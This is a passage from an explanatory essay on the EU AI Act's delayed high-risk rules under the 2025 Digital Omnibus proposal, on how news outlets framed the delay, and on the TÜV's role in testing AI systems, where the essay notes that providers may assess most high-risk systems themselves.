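By then companies were pressing for more time, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. KI Bundesverband (2025), which represents German AI companies, called the draft a first ray of hope. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, argued that firms needed time to build technical standards into their products before they faced penalties. This is reasonable, since a company would struggle to prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But job applicants and others assessed by high-risk systems would have to wait longer for protection.

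Abbou presented the delay as a response to his association and numerous European start-ups. The Reuters headline on Mukherjee and Meijer's report, *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal* (2025), attributed it to resistance from Big Tech. Both groups had wanted the delay, and a news desk that names only one shapes how readers judge the decision. Some critics thought the change too timid. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay on a constitutional law website, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that Brussels merely bought itself time.

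On 16 June 2026, some weeks after the EU's legislators had agreed on the postponement, Die Zeit published *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* ("AI makes mistakes. How the TÜV wants to stop it") (Juergens, 2026). The article is about the TÜV, the German inspection companies best known for checking whether cars are roadworthy. According to the teaser, the EU requires AI to be safe, the TÜV is one of the bodies meant to test it, and its AI Lab has to work out how to tell whether an AI deserves trust.

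That question has to be answered before any of the three usual objections. Legal rights protect nobody if an inspector can't tell whether a system respects them, and a company can't estimate its burden until it knows what the test will be. The same question is the practical problem behind Abbou's plea for time. Six weeks later, *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (Bergt, 2026) explained the next stage of the law to taz readers, including, according to its teaser, what would change in August and why important rules had moved. Juergens's focus is narrower and less tied to the calendar, which suits a weekly.

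The teaser makes independent inspection sound more general than it is. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including software that selects job applicants, the provider may assess the system itself. Outside inspectors are needed mainly for AI in products that already require their approval, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. The comparison with car inspection therefore fits an AI system that helps run a medical scanner, but a rejected job applicant may have to rely on the software company's assurance that its product meets the rules.
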